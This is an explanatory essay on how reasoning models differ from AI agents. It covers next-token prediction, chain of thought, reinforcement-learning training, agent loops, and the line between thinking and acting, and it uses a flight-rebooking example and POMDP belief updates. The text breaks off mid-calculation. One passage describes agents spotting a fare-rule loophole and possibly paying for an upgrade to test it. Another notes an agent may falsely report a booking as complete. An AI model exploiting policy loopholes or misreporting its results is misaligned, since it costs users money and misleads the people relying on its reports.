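# Reasoning Models and Agents: What Changes When an AI System Acts

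## What reasoning models and agents are

A reasoning model is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, trained to write out intermediate thoughts before it answers. An agent is a system in which a large language model pursues a goal by choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. A reasoning model's answer goes to a reader, who decides whether to act on it, while some of an agent's text goes to other software, which carries it out by, for example, opening a web page, deleting a file or paying for a ticket.

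### From next-token prediction to reasoning models

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To show what this looks like, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, split the sentence "Leiden is beautiful in summer." into seven tokens. The common words stay whole, the full stop counts as one, and the rarer "Leiden" breaks into "Lei" and "den". The model takes the tokens so far and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A small program picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. A poem and a proof both come out this way. In symbols, the probability of a text of *k* tokens is

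$$\Pr(\text{text}) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \Pr(t_j \mid t_1 t_2 \cdots t_{j-1})$$

where *t* with the subscript *j* is the *j*-th token, the large Π multiplies the factors together and the bar means "given". Each factor depends on everything to the left of the token, and that includes whatever the model itself has just written. A model can therefore use its own output as scratch paper.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers who build on Claude, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Before answering, the model writes that 1071 is 2 × 462 + 147, that 462 is 3 × 147 + 21, and that 147 is 7 × 21 with no remainder, so the answer is 21. To answer "21" immediately, the model would have to do the whole calculation in the run that produces the first token of the answer. By writing out the steps, it spreads the calculation over many runs, and each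 line needs only the numbers in the line before.

Researchers call such text a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) defined it as "a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps" leading to the final answer, and found that sufficiently large models would produce one without retraining if the prompt contained a few worked examples. Van Duijn and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 16% to 47% on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems. Part of the appeal was that a model could use more steps, and so more computation, on a harder problem.

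Prompting of this kind draws on reasoning the model has already learned from human text. Reinforcement learning goes further by training the model on its own attempts at a task. A checker scores many attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce ones like those that scored well. The method suits mathematics and programming because a computer can compare a final number with the known answer or run a program against a set of tests.

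OpenAI announced the first well-known product of this training, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, with a single attempt at each. The company's older model GPT-4o solved 12%. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and when the finished model had longer to think. During training, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and drop approaches that weren't working.

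OpenAI did not publish its training method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published one a few months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek began with a base model that had no special training in reasoning and had it attempt questions with checkable answers, 16 times each. An attempt earned reward for a correct final answer and for keeping its thoughts in a marked section before that answer. The reward did not depend on the content of the thoughts. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same AIME problems, and its chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although nobody had asked for longer ones. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent as the model began stopping to re-examine its work. R1-Zero's chains of thought were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek addressed these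 problems with further rounds of training to make R1.

Both models are now outdated, and OpenAI has deprecated o1. Reasoning models of that generation were far from being agents. For example, DeepSeek listed among R1's limitations that it could not use a search engine or a calculator, so it had only the question and its own parameters to work with.

### One turn of an agent

A tool call lifts that restriction. It is text in an agreed format that names a program and its inputs, such as a search engine and a query. The model can only write the call. The harness, which is the ordinary computer code around the model, runs it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

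*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process in Codex, OpenAI's agent for software work. Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the current folder and the agent's permissions, and the user's request. The model writes a thought about how to approach the task, then a tool call with a command that prints the README, and stops. The harness runs the command on the user's computer and adds the thought, the call and the printed file to the end of the prompt. Then it runs the model again on the longer text.

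The printed file is an observation, meaning whatever the environment (here the user's computer) returns to the agent. The model can take the file into account in its next thought and might edit it with its next call. The loop repeats until the model writes an ordinary message with no tool call, such as a report that the diagram is now in place. That message ends the turn and returns control to the user.

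The model keeps nothing between runs, so Codex sends the full record every time. The prompt therefore grows with each call, and a single turn can contain hundreds of calls. A model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once, so the harness eventually has to replace the record with a shorter version. The model's thoughts also have to be preserved. Anthropic requires developers who return a tool's result to Claude to include the earlier thoughts, complete and unaltered, so that the model can continue from the reasoning that led to the call.

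Editing the README, unlike printing it, changed a file on the computer. Bolin concludes that an agent's output includes more than its closing message. Often the main output is the code the agent has written or altered on the user's machine.

### Rebooking a flight, from screenshots and on the live site

One task, in two versions, serves as an example throughout. A traveller has a Friday ticket from Newark to Los Angeles but now needs to arrive by Thursday evening.

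In the screenshot version, a model receives the fare rules and screenshots of the airline's site showing the booking and Thursday's flights and prices. It must name the flight the traveller should switch to. The rules can come from *τ-bench* (2024), which tests models in the role of an airline's service agent. Under these rules, a traveller can change flights on any ticket except basic economy, as long as the origin, destination and type of trip stay the same. A traveller with any ticket can also change cabins by paying the difference. The model checks the ticket against the rules, discards the flights that land too late, and chooses from the rest. Anyone with the same screenshots can check its answer. If the answer is wrong, the booking is unchanged and the traveller may still notice the mistake.

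In the live version, the model must make the switch. It has the traveller's login and payment card, and a browser that the harness operates on the model's instructions. The fare rules are the same as before, and the traveller still wants to arrive by Thursday evening.

The most obvious added difficulty is that the agent starts without all the information it needs. In the screenshot version, somebody has already found and captured the pages that matter. On the live site, the agent has to find the booking, learn what kind of ticket it is and look up the alternatives, and it doesn't know what is on a page until it opens it. Some of what it needs may be far from the booking pages. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports that United banned these agents in November 2026 on the grounds that they pose security risks and could violate federal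 rules. Screenshots of fares and schedules could easily omit the ban, and it doesn't change which flight is best, but an agent on United's site needs to know about it before doing anything else.

Prices can also change after an agent takes a screenshot. According to the Canadian Transportation Agency's *Tickets, tariffs and reservations*, fares and flights change constantly and are firm only after full payment. The Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Flight prices and bookings* warns that a price can change during booking. An agent may reason correctly when comparing two flights and still find the cheaper one gone when it reaches the payment page.

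An agent can also make mistakes when it buys something. In the simulated airline of *τ-bench*, the booking system does not check whether a flight change obeys the rules, and the agent has instructions to check this before it makes the call. If the agent misreads a rule and requests a forbidden change, the change goes through. Real airline sites presumably catch more of these errors, but they cannot detect that the agent chose Wednesday when the traveller wanted Thursday.

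Unclear rules also matter more when an agent can make payments. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines a case under the same fare rules in which a passenger with a basic-economy ticket wants different flights. The rules forbid changing flights on that ticket but allow changing cabin, and they don't make clear whether an upgraded ticket still counts as basic economy. All three models tested noticed this possible workaround, but they disagreed about whether it was allowed. In the screenshot version, a model can explain both readings and stop, but on the live site the agent has to ask someone, give up, or buy the upgrade and see whether the airline allows the change. If the airline refuses, the traveller has paid for an upgrade on a flight they didn't want.

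Finally, the live version produces a reservation in the airline's database, while the screenshot version produces only text, which a reader can judge by reading it. The live agent may end with a message that the traveller is booked for Thursday, but the message may be false because the payment failed or the last confirmation page never loaded. Someone has to look up the booking to find out whether the agent succeeded.

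### One model, two uses

In 2024 it made sense to think of reasoning models as separate products. For about a year after that, the companies building them debated how separate to keep them. Junyang Lin, who worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, describes the Qwen team's experience in a March 2026 essay, *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. At the start of 2025, many in the team wanted a single model that would decide, based on the request, whether to answer at once or think first, and for how long. They tried this with Qwen3, a hybrid model with a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode. Later in 2025 the team went back to separate "Instruct" and "Thinking" models, with the Instruct models trained to follow instructions without long deliberation first.

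Lin attributes the difficulty to training data. Customers who run the same simple job in bulk want short, cheap, predictable answers, while a thinking model earns its reward by using more tokens and trying alternatives. If the two kinds of data are mixed carelessly, the model rambles when it thinks and is less crisp when it doesn't. Other developers merged the modes anyway. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet let users choose between an ordinary response and extended thinking, and GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's V3.1 were also hybrids. Claude 4 could then think between tool calls, which brought the chain of thought inside the agent loop.

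By late 2026 something close to the Qwen team's original wish had become routine, at least at Anthropic. Its current models decide for themselves whether a request needs thought and how much, within an effort setting that the developer chooses, and they can skip thinking on an easy one. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 a developer cannot switch thinking off at all. Thinking between tool calls is automatic. (Users see at most a summary of these thoughts, written by a different model.)

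So "reasoning model" and "agent" now mostly name two ways of using a model. Claude Opus 5.5 can do the flight task both ways. Given the screenshots and no tools, it thinks and names a flight. If a harness gives it a browser and the traveller's card, it thinks, clicks, looks at the resulting page and thinks again, and eventually buys a flight with the card.

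## Where thinking ends and acting begins

Researchers have drawn the line between thinking and acting in several places. When a model rebooks a flight, its thoughts about fares are easy to distinguish from its instructions to click. The distinction is harder to make when a model uses a calculator, zooms in on part of a photograph or writes itself a note.

### Four definitions

An influential definition comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, who introduced a way of prompting a model to alternate between thoughts and actions. In their experiments with factual questions, the model had three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on that page, and finish with an answer. To this set of actions, *A*, they added the set *L* of everything the model can write in ordinary language:

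$$\hat{A} = A \cup L$$

A thought is anything from *L*. It "does not affect the external environment", so the environment sends nothing back. A thought changes only the context, which is the record the model reads before its next step. If *c* with the subscript *t* is the context at step *t*, the next context is one of these:

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t,\ \text{thought}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad c_{t+1} = (c_t,\ \text{action},\ o_{t+1})$$

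where *o* is the observation that follows an action. After a thought, everything new in the context came from the model. After an action, some of it came from outside.

This affected how the model failed. Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with plain chain of thought by testing Google's PaLM on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. Accuracy was similar, at 27.4% for ReAct and 29.4% for chain of thought, so the researchers read 200 attempts by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of the ReAct failures. But faulty reasoning caused 47% of the ReAct failures, against 16% for chain of thought, and the model often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% of the ReAct failures came from searches that returned nothing useful.

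*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance on the text game ALFWorld to worked examples that closely resembled the test problems, rather than to the alternation of thoughts and actions. This is a good reason to doubt the prompting method, but the definition of a thought doesn't depend on whether the method works.

The ReAct definition puts looking something up and changing something in the same category. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) separates them. It first divides an agent's output into text, which people or programs interpret "without directly altering the external state", and actions. It then divides actions into those that acquire new information through a tool and those that modify the state of a physical or simulated environment. On the airline's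 site, opening the fare rules acquires information, while paying for the new flight modifies the state.

Other definitions apply to whole systems. In *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, Lin defines an agent by its "closed-loop interaction with the world", meaning that it acts, finds out what happened and revises its plan. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows by what determines the steps. In a workflow, code written in advance fixes the order in which models and tools run. One of Anthropic's examples is having a model write marketing copy and then translate it. In an agent, the model directs the process and decides which tools to use. A workflow could also rebook the flight, by always opening the booking, fetching Thursday's flights, asking a model to pick one and paying for it. That system would spend the traveller's money, but the model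 would decide only which flight to take.

Some writers use these words differently. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes almost the same distinction for models that handle images. But it uses "MLLM agent" for the system with the fixed workflow, which Anthropic would not call an agent, and "agentic MLLM" for the model that chooses its own steps. Willison, in a post also titled *Building effective agents*, complains that most people who talk about agents assume everyone else shares their definition.

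### Moves that help a player think

Cognitive scientists faced a related problem long before language models existed. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) studied people playing Tetris, a video game in which the player moves and rotates falling shapes to fill complete rows. They called a move pragmatic if it serves mainly to bring the player closer to a physical goal, such as getting a piece into a gap, and epistemic if it serves mainly to make the player's thinking faster, easier or more reliable.

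Players rotated pieces more than they needed to. If every move were pragmatic, they would have decided where a piece should go and then rotated it only as far as needed, an average of 1.5 rotations for a piece with four orientations. They sometimes began rotating before the whole piece was on the screen, which exposes its hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. They did this more often when the visible part could have belonged to several different pieces.

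Once a piece is fully visible, rotating it can still save mental work. A player can turn a piece on the screen in about 100 milliseconds, while Kirsh and Maglio estimated from a pilot test with three players that imagining the same turn takes 800 to 1,200. In their clearest example, which occurred in about 1% of drops, the player moved the piece sideways to the wall and back before dropping it. This gained nothing on the board, but it let the player count columns and check that the piece was lined up. Players tended to do it before long drops, where misjudging the column is easier. The average drop after such a check was 19 to 20 squares, compared with 13 to 16 normally. Players clearly do make these kinds of moves, though later studies disagree about whether better players make more of them.

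All these moves change the board, so by the ReAct definition they are actions, yet some of them serve the same purpose as a thought. Kirsh and Maglio also point out that one rotation can do both jobs, by turning a piece towards its final position and helping the player recognise it. It is therefore risky to sort an agent's steps by purpose alone. Their definition of epistemic action covers information that is "hidden or hard to compute mentally", but hidden information and information that is hard to compute matter separately for AI systems. The part of a piece that is still off the screen is hidden, and the player cannot discover it by thinking. A player who can see the whole piece could work out how it looks when turned, but finds it quicker to press the key.

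### Three tests

These definitions draw on three properties, and each can serve as a test of a step.

A step passes the change test if it changes something outside the system, which consists of the model, its harness and the record of the current attempt. The only changes that count are those that affect the task, what can happen later, or other people. Otherwise every step would pass, since running a model uses electricity.

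Under the information test, a step counts as acting if it brings in information the system could not have computed. The test follows Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), who in *Position* treat reasoning and acting as two ways of getting knowledge and separate them by where the information comes from. Reasoning recombines what is already in the model's parameters and context, while external tools can supply something that was in neither. In one of their examples, two agents are asked whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers. One looks up each man and the other answers from memory. Both answer correctly, but for a model that already knows the answer, the searches add nothing except perhaps confirmation.

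Whether a search passes the information test depends on the model, because models differ in what they can reliably do by reasoning alone. Wang and colleagues call the limit of this ability the model's knowledge boundary, and it varies with the model's training. A model has no exact measure of its own boundary, so it has to estimate its chance of succeeding without a tool.

The control test is whether the model chooses the next step itself. It comes from Anthropic's distinction, but the issue is older than language models. The textbook section *Reasoning and Acting* describes a robot that paints the same car parts all day. It senses that a part is in position and carries out movements its designers fixed in advance. It wouldn't detect that a different sort of part had arrived. The robot changes the world and receives information from it, so it passes the other two tests, but it fails the control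 test because its designers made its decisions before it was switched on.

A reasoning model with no tools can choose what to do next. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, learned to stop and re-examine its work. Passing the control test is therefore not enough to make a system an agent. Lin's closed loop requires both control and information, because the model has to choose its next step based on something it has just learned from outside.

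### Eight hard cases

Applied to steps that are hard to classify, the tests often disagree.

| Step | Does it change anything outside the system? | Does it bring in information the system could not have computed? | Does the model choose the next step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator call | No | Not in principle, but the result is more reliable | Yes, unless code sends every sum to the calculator and fixes what follows |
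| Code in a sealed sandbox | Only inside the sandbox | Usually not in principle; yes if the code reads data the model hasn't seen | Yes, if the model sees the result and can try something else |
| Cropping an image | No | Not if the model already received the same detail | Yes, if the model decides where to look next |
| Web search | Very little | Yes, unless the model already knew the answer | Yes in an agent; no if code always searches once and then asks for an answer |
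| Saved note | Yes, if other people or programs can use it | Not when the model writes it | Yes, unless the harness saves notes on a fixed schedule |
| Imagined future image | No | No | Yes, unless code always asks for an image and then an answer |
| Email | Yes | Not by itself, though a reply may | Yes in an agent; no if code sends each draft and stops |
| Chat reply that persuades someone to act | Yes, through that person | Not by itself, though the person's response may | No, the person does |

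Calling a calculator is close to thinking, because a model can also multiply two long numbers by writing out the steps. The calculator gives the same product with less risk of error, which fits the "hard to compute" half of Kirsh and Maglio's definition. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which proposes a general scheme for describing such systems, groups calculators with search engines as "single-use" digital environments. This makes sense for an engineer, because in both cases the harness sends a request to another program and waits. But it hides an important difference, which is that only the search engine may return something the model could not have produced by reasoning.

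Running code in a sandbox, which is a walled-off computing environment, can be a form of thinking on a much larger scale. If the program has fixed inputs and no source of randomness, its text determines its output, and a model could in principle trace it line by line. No model will trace a billion operations that way, so in practice it has to run the program to learn the result. Running code goes beyond thinking if the program reads a data file the model hasn't opened or runs tests that somebody else wrote, because the output then depends on facts that were not in the context. Even in a sealed sandbox, whether the run changes anything outside depends on whether the harness deletes the files afterwards or delivers them to a user.

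Whether cropping an image counts as thinking or acting depends on what the model has already seen. Notes on a 2025 conference talk by AI Engineer describe how a model can call a tool to crop an image, examine a detail and continue reasoning with the result. OpenAI calls this sort of work "thinking with images", and some researchers contrast it with agent frameworks. If the model already has every pixel, a crop only directs its attention. But if the harness shrank a large photograph before passing it to the model, a crop from the original can add information. A street sign that was a grey smudge may become legible, and the model could not have worked out the sign's text from the smudge.

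A web search and a saved note are both tool calls, and both leave the user's affairs much as they were. But the documentation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, gives web search as an example of a tool that reaches an "open world" of unpredictable or changing things, and memory access as an example of a tool that works in a closed one. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* likewise treats writing to the agent's long-term memory as an internal action. A saved note is similar to a string tied around a finger as a reminder, which Kirsh and Maglio count as an epistemic action. A note stops being internal once it sits in a shared folder where a colleague or another agent might act on it. Even a private note can outlast the task and mislead the model later, which an ordinary thought cannot do once the harness has discarded it.

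An imagined future image fails the first two tests. A model for a household robot might generate a picture of a cupboard as it would look with the door open. The picture may be new to the model and useful, but it comes entirely from the model's parameters and the images already in its context. Lombrozo's *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* reviews cases in which people and AI systems gain knowledge without new observations, for instance through thought experiments or by explaining something to themselves. Because a conclusion can be surprising without coming from outside, the information test has to depend on the source of the information. If the picture shows cups on a shelf that is actually empty, the robot can correct the error only by opening the cupboard.

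Sending an email plainly changes something outside the system. A persuasive chat reply is the hardest case to classify. Suppose a model with no tools tells the traveller to change flights at once because the fare is about to rise, and the traveller makes the same booking an agent would have made. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the reply is still text because it does not "directly" alter anything. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* counts conversation with people as an external action, along with controlling a robot and navigating a website. The second classification describes the effects better, since the reply changed what the traveller believed and did. But the first reflects the fact that the traveller could have refused, whereas a harness that receives a payment instruction may check permissions but won't ordinarily assess whether the flight is a good idea.

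### Is every token already an action?

One objection is that there is no real line between thinking and acting, because a model acts whenever it produces a token. The terminology of reinforcement learning supports this. In the older form of training that Zhang and colleagues describe, the model's whole response is a single action, even if it consists only of text. Yao and colleagues also expand the set of actions to include thoughts. In philosophy, *Reasoning and its limits* defends a similar view, that reasoning is a kind of action, and argues that common objections to it rest on assumptions that could also rule out the clearest cases of action.

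*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) includes reasoning steps in its formal model of an agent and calls them "internal reasoning actions". These steps use tokens and time, but in the model they leave the environment unchanged. External actions, such as changing a database or sending a message, move the environment to a new state that the agent can't predict with certainty. A system can therefore write ten plans and discard nine, but it can't safely make ten payments to see which works best.

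The formal model assumes that the environment stays the same while the AI model thinks. In practice, a Tetris piece keeps falling and a fare can change. The delay can therefore have consequences outside the system, although the thought itself doesn't cause the change. A thought can also influence people if the harness displays it to them, just as a chat reply can. So the objection is right about the word "action" and reveals some gaps in the definition of a thought, but it gives no reason to ignore the difference between writing "pay $200" in a plan and paying $200.

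### Does the distinction describe harnesses rather than models?

The other objection starts from that last example: the distinction between thinking and acting seems to depend only on the surrounding software, not on the model. Exactly the same payment instruction from a model moves money if the harness is connected to a bank card and is just text if nothing is connected. Likewise, Claude Opus 5.5 can either name a flight from screenshots or book one on a live site.

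The change test depends largely on the harness, whose tools and permissions determine whether an output changes anything. It therefore makes little sense to judge how dangerous a tool call is without knowing what it is connected to. The information test depends on the model, since a search that one model needs may be redundant for another in the same harness that knows different things. The control test depends on both, because the harness has to leave the choice of steps to the model, and the model has to be able to choose well.

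Yao and colleagues' experiments show that this ability can depend on training. When they prompted two smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, to answer HotpotQA questions, ReAct did worst of the four methods they compared. The models had trouble learning both to reason and to act from a few examples in the prompt. The researchers then trained them further on 3,000 successful attempts, including the thoughts, actions and observations, which changed the models' parameters but not the Wikipedia tool. After this training, ReAct did best of the four methods, and the 8-billion-parameter model using it outperformed the 62-billion-parameter model using any of the prompting methods.

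Lin goes further and argues that the object of training is now the agent together with its harness and environment. If so, a model's parameters can retain the effects of a particular harness even when someone later uses the model without tools.

### Differences of degree

Thinking and acting differ in several ways that can vary separately, and each is a matter of degree, so no single line divides them. A web search may bring in a lot of information while changing almost nothing. A workflow that sends a model's drafts to thousands of customers changes a lot but gives the model no control over the process. A model working on a proof may choose every step for an hour without receiving anything from outside.

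Engineers already label tools in roughly this way. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes separate labels for whether a tool only reads, whether it may be destructive, whether repeating a call has no further effect, and whether it reaches the open world. Deleting a file is destructive, but repeating the call does nothing more, whereas repeating a call that sends an email sends a second copy. If a developer omits the labels, the defaults are cautious: the tool may change or destroy things, have further effects if repeated, and reach the open world. The labels are only hints, so a tool marked as read-only could still write something.

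The properties tend to reinforce each other. An action that changes state usually returns an observation, even if only a confirmation or an error, and the model may not have been able to predict it. Control is then more useful, because the best next step depends on that observation. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where developers cannot predict the number of steps or fix a path in advance. When they can, a workflow is more predictable and often cheaper.

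A practical convention is to call an output an action if the harness carries it out, even if it only adds two numbers. A calculator call is then an information-gathering action, though a borderline one, and an imagined image remains a thought. Opening the booking page and paying for the ticket are both actions, but opening the wrong page usually wastes a few seconds, while a mistaken payment may cost the traveller the fare.

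## From one answer to a sequence of decisions

The standard way to describe a decision problem in reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It lists the situations that can arise, the choices available, where each choice may lead and how good the results are. "Markov" means that the current situation contains everything that bears on what happens next, so also knowing the past would not help predict it. Zhang and colleagues use MDPs to contrast training a model to answer with training it to act.

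### One step or many

Zhang and colleagues describe the older form of training, in which the whole response is one action, as a "degenerate" Markov decision process (MDP) with a single step. They treat acting as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent takes many steps and sees only part of the situation. The elements for the flight task are as follows.

| Element | Naming a flight from screenshots | Rebooking on the live site |
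|---|---|---|
| State *s*, the full situation | The prompt | The booking, the seats left on every flight, the page now open, the money on the card |
| Observation *o*, what the model receives | The whole state | The page now open |
| Action *a*, what the model puts out | One complete response | Text, or a command such as a click or a payment |
| Transition *P*, how the state changes | The episode ends, with certainty | A new state follows, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action |
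| Reward *R*, the score | One number for the response | A number for completing the task, sometimes with smaller ones for progress |
| Horizon *T*, the number of steps | 1 | More than 1, sometimes hundreds |

Training tries to make the average score as high as possible. For a single answer and for a sequence of actions, the two averages are

$$J_{\text{answer}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(a)\,] \qquad\qquad J_{\text{act}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

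where 𝔼 means the average over everything that might happen and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In Zhang and colleagues' equations, the agent chooses each action from its current observation, which generally doesn't give it enough information to choose well. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example with two states that look identical. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent to the other state and earns a reward, while the other leaves it in place and incurs a penalty. The rewarded action is different in each state. An agent that always responds to the same observation with the same action is rewarded at most once and then penalized at every step. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two and choose wrongly at most once.

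More recent definitions therefore give the agent its whole history. In Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, the action at step *t* depends on

$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The agent's policy is the rule that turns this history into an action. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) also put a thought between each observation and the next action.

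### Length is not the difference

The distinction between one step and many is less clear than it looks, because a written answer can count as either. *From r to Q* (2024) treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. A chain of thought with 10,000 tokens then has a horizon of 10,000 steps, which is more than the number of tool calls in most agents' records. *CPGD* (2025) presents the token-level and response-level descriptions as two common models of the same training. The total reward can also be the same under both. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the token that ends the response earns the score for the whole text, and every other token earns zero.

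The two descriptions are interchangeable because of the transition. When a model adds a token, the next state is

$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t)$$

which is just the old text with the new token on the end. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out, all the randomness is in the model's choice of token and none is in what follows from it. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that the apparent sequence therefore collapses into a contextual bandit, a problem in which one sees a situation, makes a single choice and collects a payoff.

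Reasoning can still be hard even though the effect of each token on the text is fully predictable. A model looking for a proof may be unable to tell which text would be one. But it can try a line of argument, delete it and start again from the same state, and the problem will not have changed.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, show where this stops being true for an agent. In their model, each token joins the text as before until the agent finishes its step. Then a tool's output or a user's message arrives, and the agent could not have computed it from the text so far. (A formula for scoring individual tokens, which relies on known transitions, also fails at this point.)

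An agent's state also includes more than its text. *Belayer* (2026) describes a system for recovering from crashes during training. The system can resume a pure reasoning attempt from the text written so far, but to resume an agent's attempt, it must also restore the files and running programs as they were at that point in the text, because the agent's earlier commands may have changed them.

Acting usually adds unknown transitions and observations from outside. A task doesn't have these just because it is long or uses a tool. For example, an agent renaming a hundred files in a sandbox can write all the commands in advance and run them without looking at any output, if it already knows the file names and exactly what the renaming command does. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, state the general rule: a simple sequence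 of actions is enough if the starting state is known and every action has a certain result. Conversely, a model with no tools faces unknown transitions in a conversation, since it can't be sure what the other person will write.

An agent can be uncertain about what its action will do even when nothing is left to chance. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models web browsing, games and other agent tasks with deterministic transitions. The agents still can't predict what a click will do, because the result depends on parts of the state they haven't seen. For example, a booking will succeed if the flight has one seat left and fail if it is full, but the agent doesn't know which is the case.

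### A flight that may be full

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose flight A costs $200 and, given everything the agent knows, has a seat with probability 0.7. Flight B certainly has a seat, and the airline will charge $300 to exchange the old ticket for one on B. The old ticket is non-refundable, and the traveller can't hold it and a ticket for A at the same time.

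One plan is to cancel the old ticket and then buy A. If A turns out to be full, there is no longer a ticket to exchange, and the only way left to arrive by Thursday evening is a $500 fare. This is an open-loop plan, meaning a sequence of actions fixed in advance, whatever the agent observes on the way. Its average cost in dollars is

$$0.7 \times 200 + 0.3 \times 500 = 290$$

Exchanging the old ticket for B immediately costs 300, so cancelling it and hoping to get A is slightly better.

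Now suppose the agent can first open the page that shows A's free seats, at a cost of $5 in computing and delay. If there is a seat, it cancels the old ticket and buys A. If not, it still has the old ticket and exchanges it for B. This is a closed-loop policy, a rule that chooses each action in the light of the observations so far. The average cost falls to

$$5 + 0.7 \times 200 + 0.3 \times 300 = 235$$

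The look saves $55 on average because it comes before the cancellation, when the agent can still choose B.

More reasoning can't replace checking the flight. Reasoning can correct a badly estimated probability, and it may be how the agent notices that cancelling first is risky. But the 0.7 already reflects everything the agent knows about the flight, so thinking longer can't turn it into a yes or a no. Without that answer, the best the agent can do is $290.

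A reasoning model can work out the closed-loop policy in advance. Kaelbling and colleagues draw such policies as trees. The first action is at the top, and each action has a branch for every possible observation, leading to the next action. The tree for this example is small: look, then buy A or exchange for B. A model with only screenshots could write it out as advice, and the traveller could open the page and follow the branch that matches what it shows. But a tree ten actions deep has 1,023 nodes even with only two possible observations after each action, and a web page can show far more than two things. Agents usually decide as they go, so they only have to plan for the branch they are on.

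### Beliefs

So far the page has always been right. In reality, an airline's page may be slow to update. Suppose it shows "available" 95% of the time when A has a seat and 20% of the time when it doesn't. The agent looks and sees "available". By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after one has seen an effect, the probability of a seat is now

$$\Pr(\text{seat} \mid \text{available}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.7}{0.95 \times 0.7 + 0.20 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.665}{0.725} \approx 0.917$$

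The top of the fraction is the probability that there is a seat and the page shows it. The bottom adds the probability that there is no seat and the page shows one anyway. If the page shows "sold out" instead, the same calculation gives

$$\Pr(\text{seat} \mid \text{sold out}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.7}{0.05 \times 0.7 + 0.80 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.035}{0.275} \approx 0.127$$

Kaelbling and colleagues call such a set of probabilities, one for every state the world might be in, a belief state. They split an agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief after each action and observation, and a policy, which chooses the next action from the belief. Tracking only the most likely state isn't enough. A free seat is the most likely state at both 0.7 and 0.917, but an agent at 0.7 has much more reason to check before it cancels anything.

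The general update has two stages. If *b* is the old belief, *a* the action and *o* the observation, the new probability of a state *s′* is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\; \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum predicts how likely the action was to lead to *s′*, taking into account every state the world might have been in. The factor *O* then corrects this prediction by how likely the observation would be in *s′*, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

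The flight example has needed only the correction so far because opening a page doesn't change how many seats are free. But if a free seat has a one-in-ten chance of selling before the agent reaches the payment page, prediction lowers the probability from 0.917 to about 0.826. This stage is easy to forget. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) acknowledges that an earlier version of its algorithm left it out, which gives wrong beliefs whenever the state can change between observations.

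A properly computed belief can replace the entire history. Suppose the agent loads the page twice, with independent errors, and sees "available" once and "sold out" once. The probability of a seat is 0.409 whichever it sees first. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that further detail about past actions and observations would give the agent no more information about the present state. Treating the belief as the state therefore turns a POMDP into an ordinary MDP.

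### What an observation is worth

With a probability *p* of a seat, cancelling and trying for A costs 500 − 300*p* on average, which beats B's 300 only if *p* is above two thirds. After "available" the agent should therefore buy A, and after "sold out" it should take B. Including the price of the look, the average cost is

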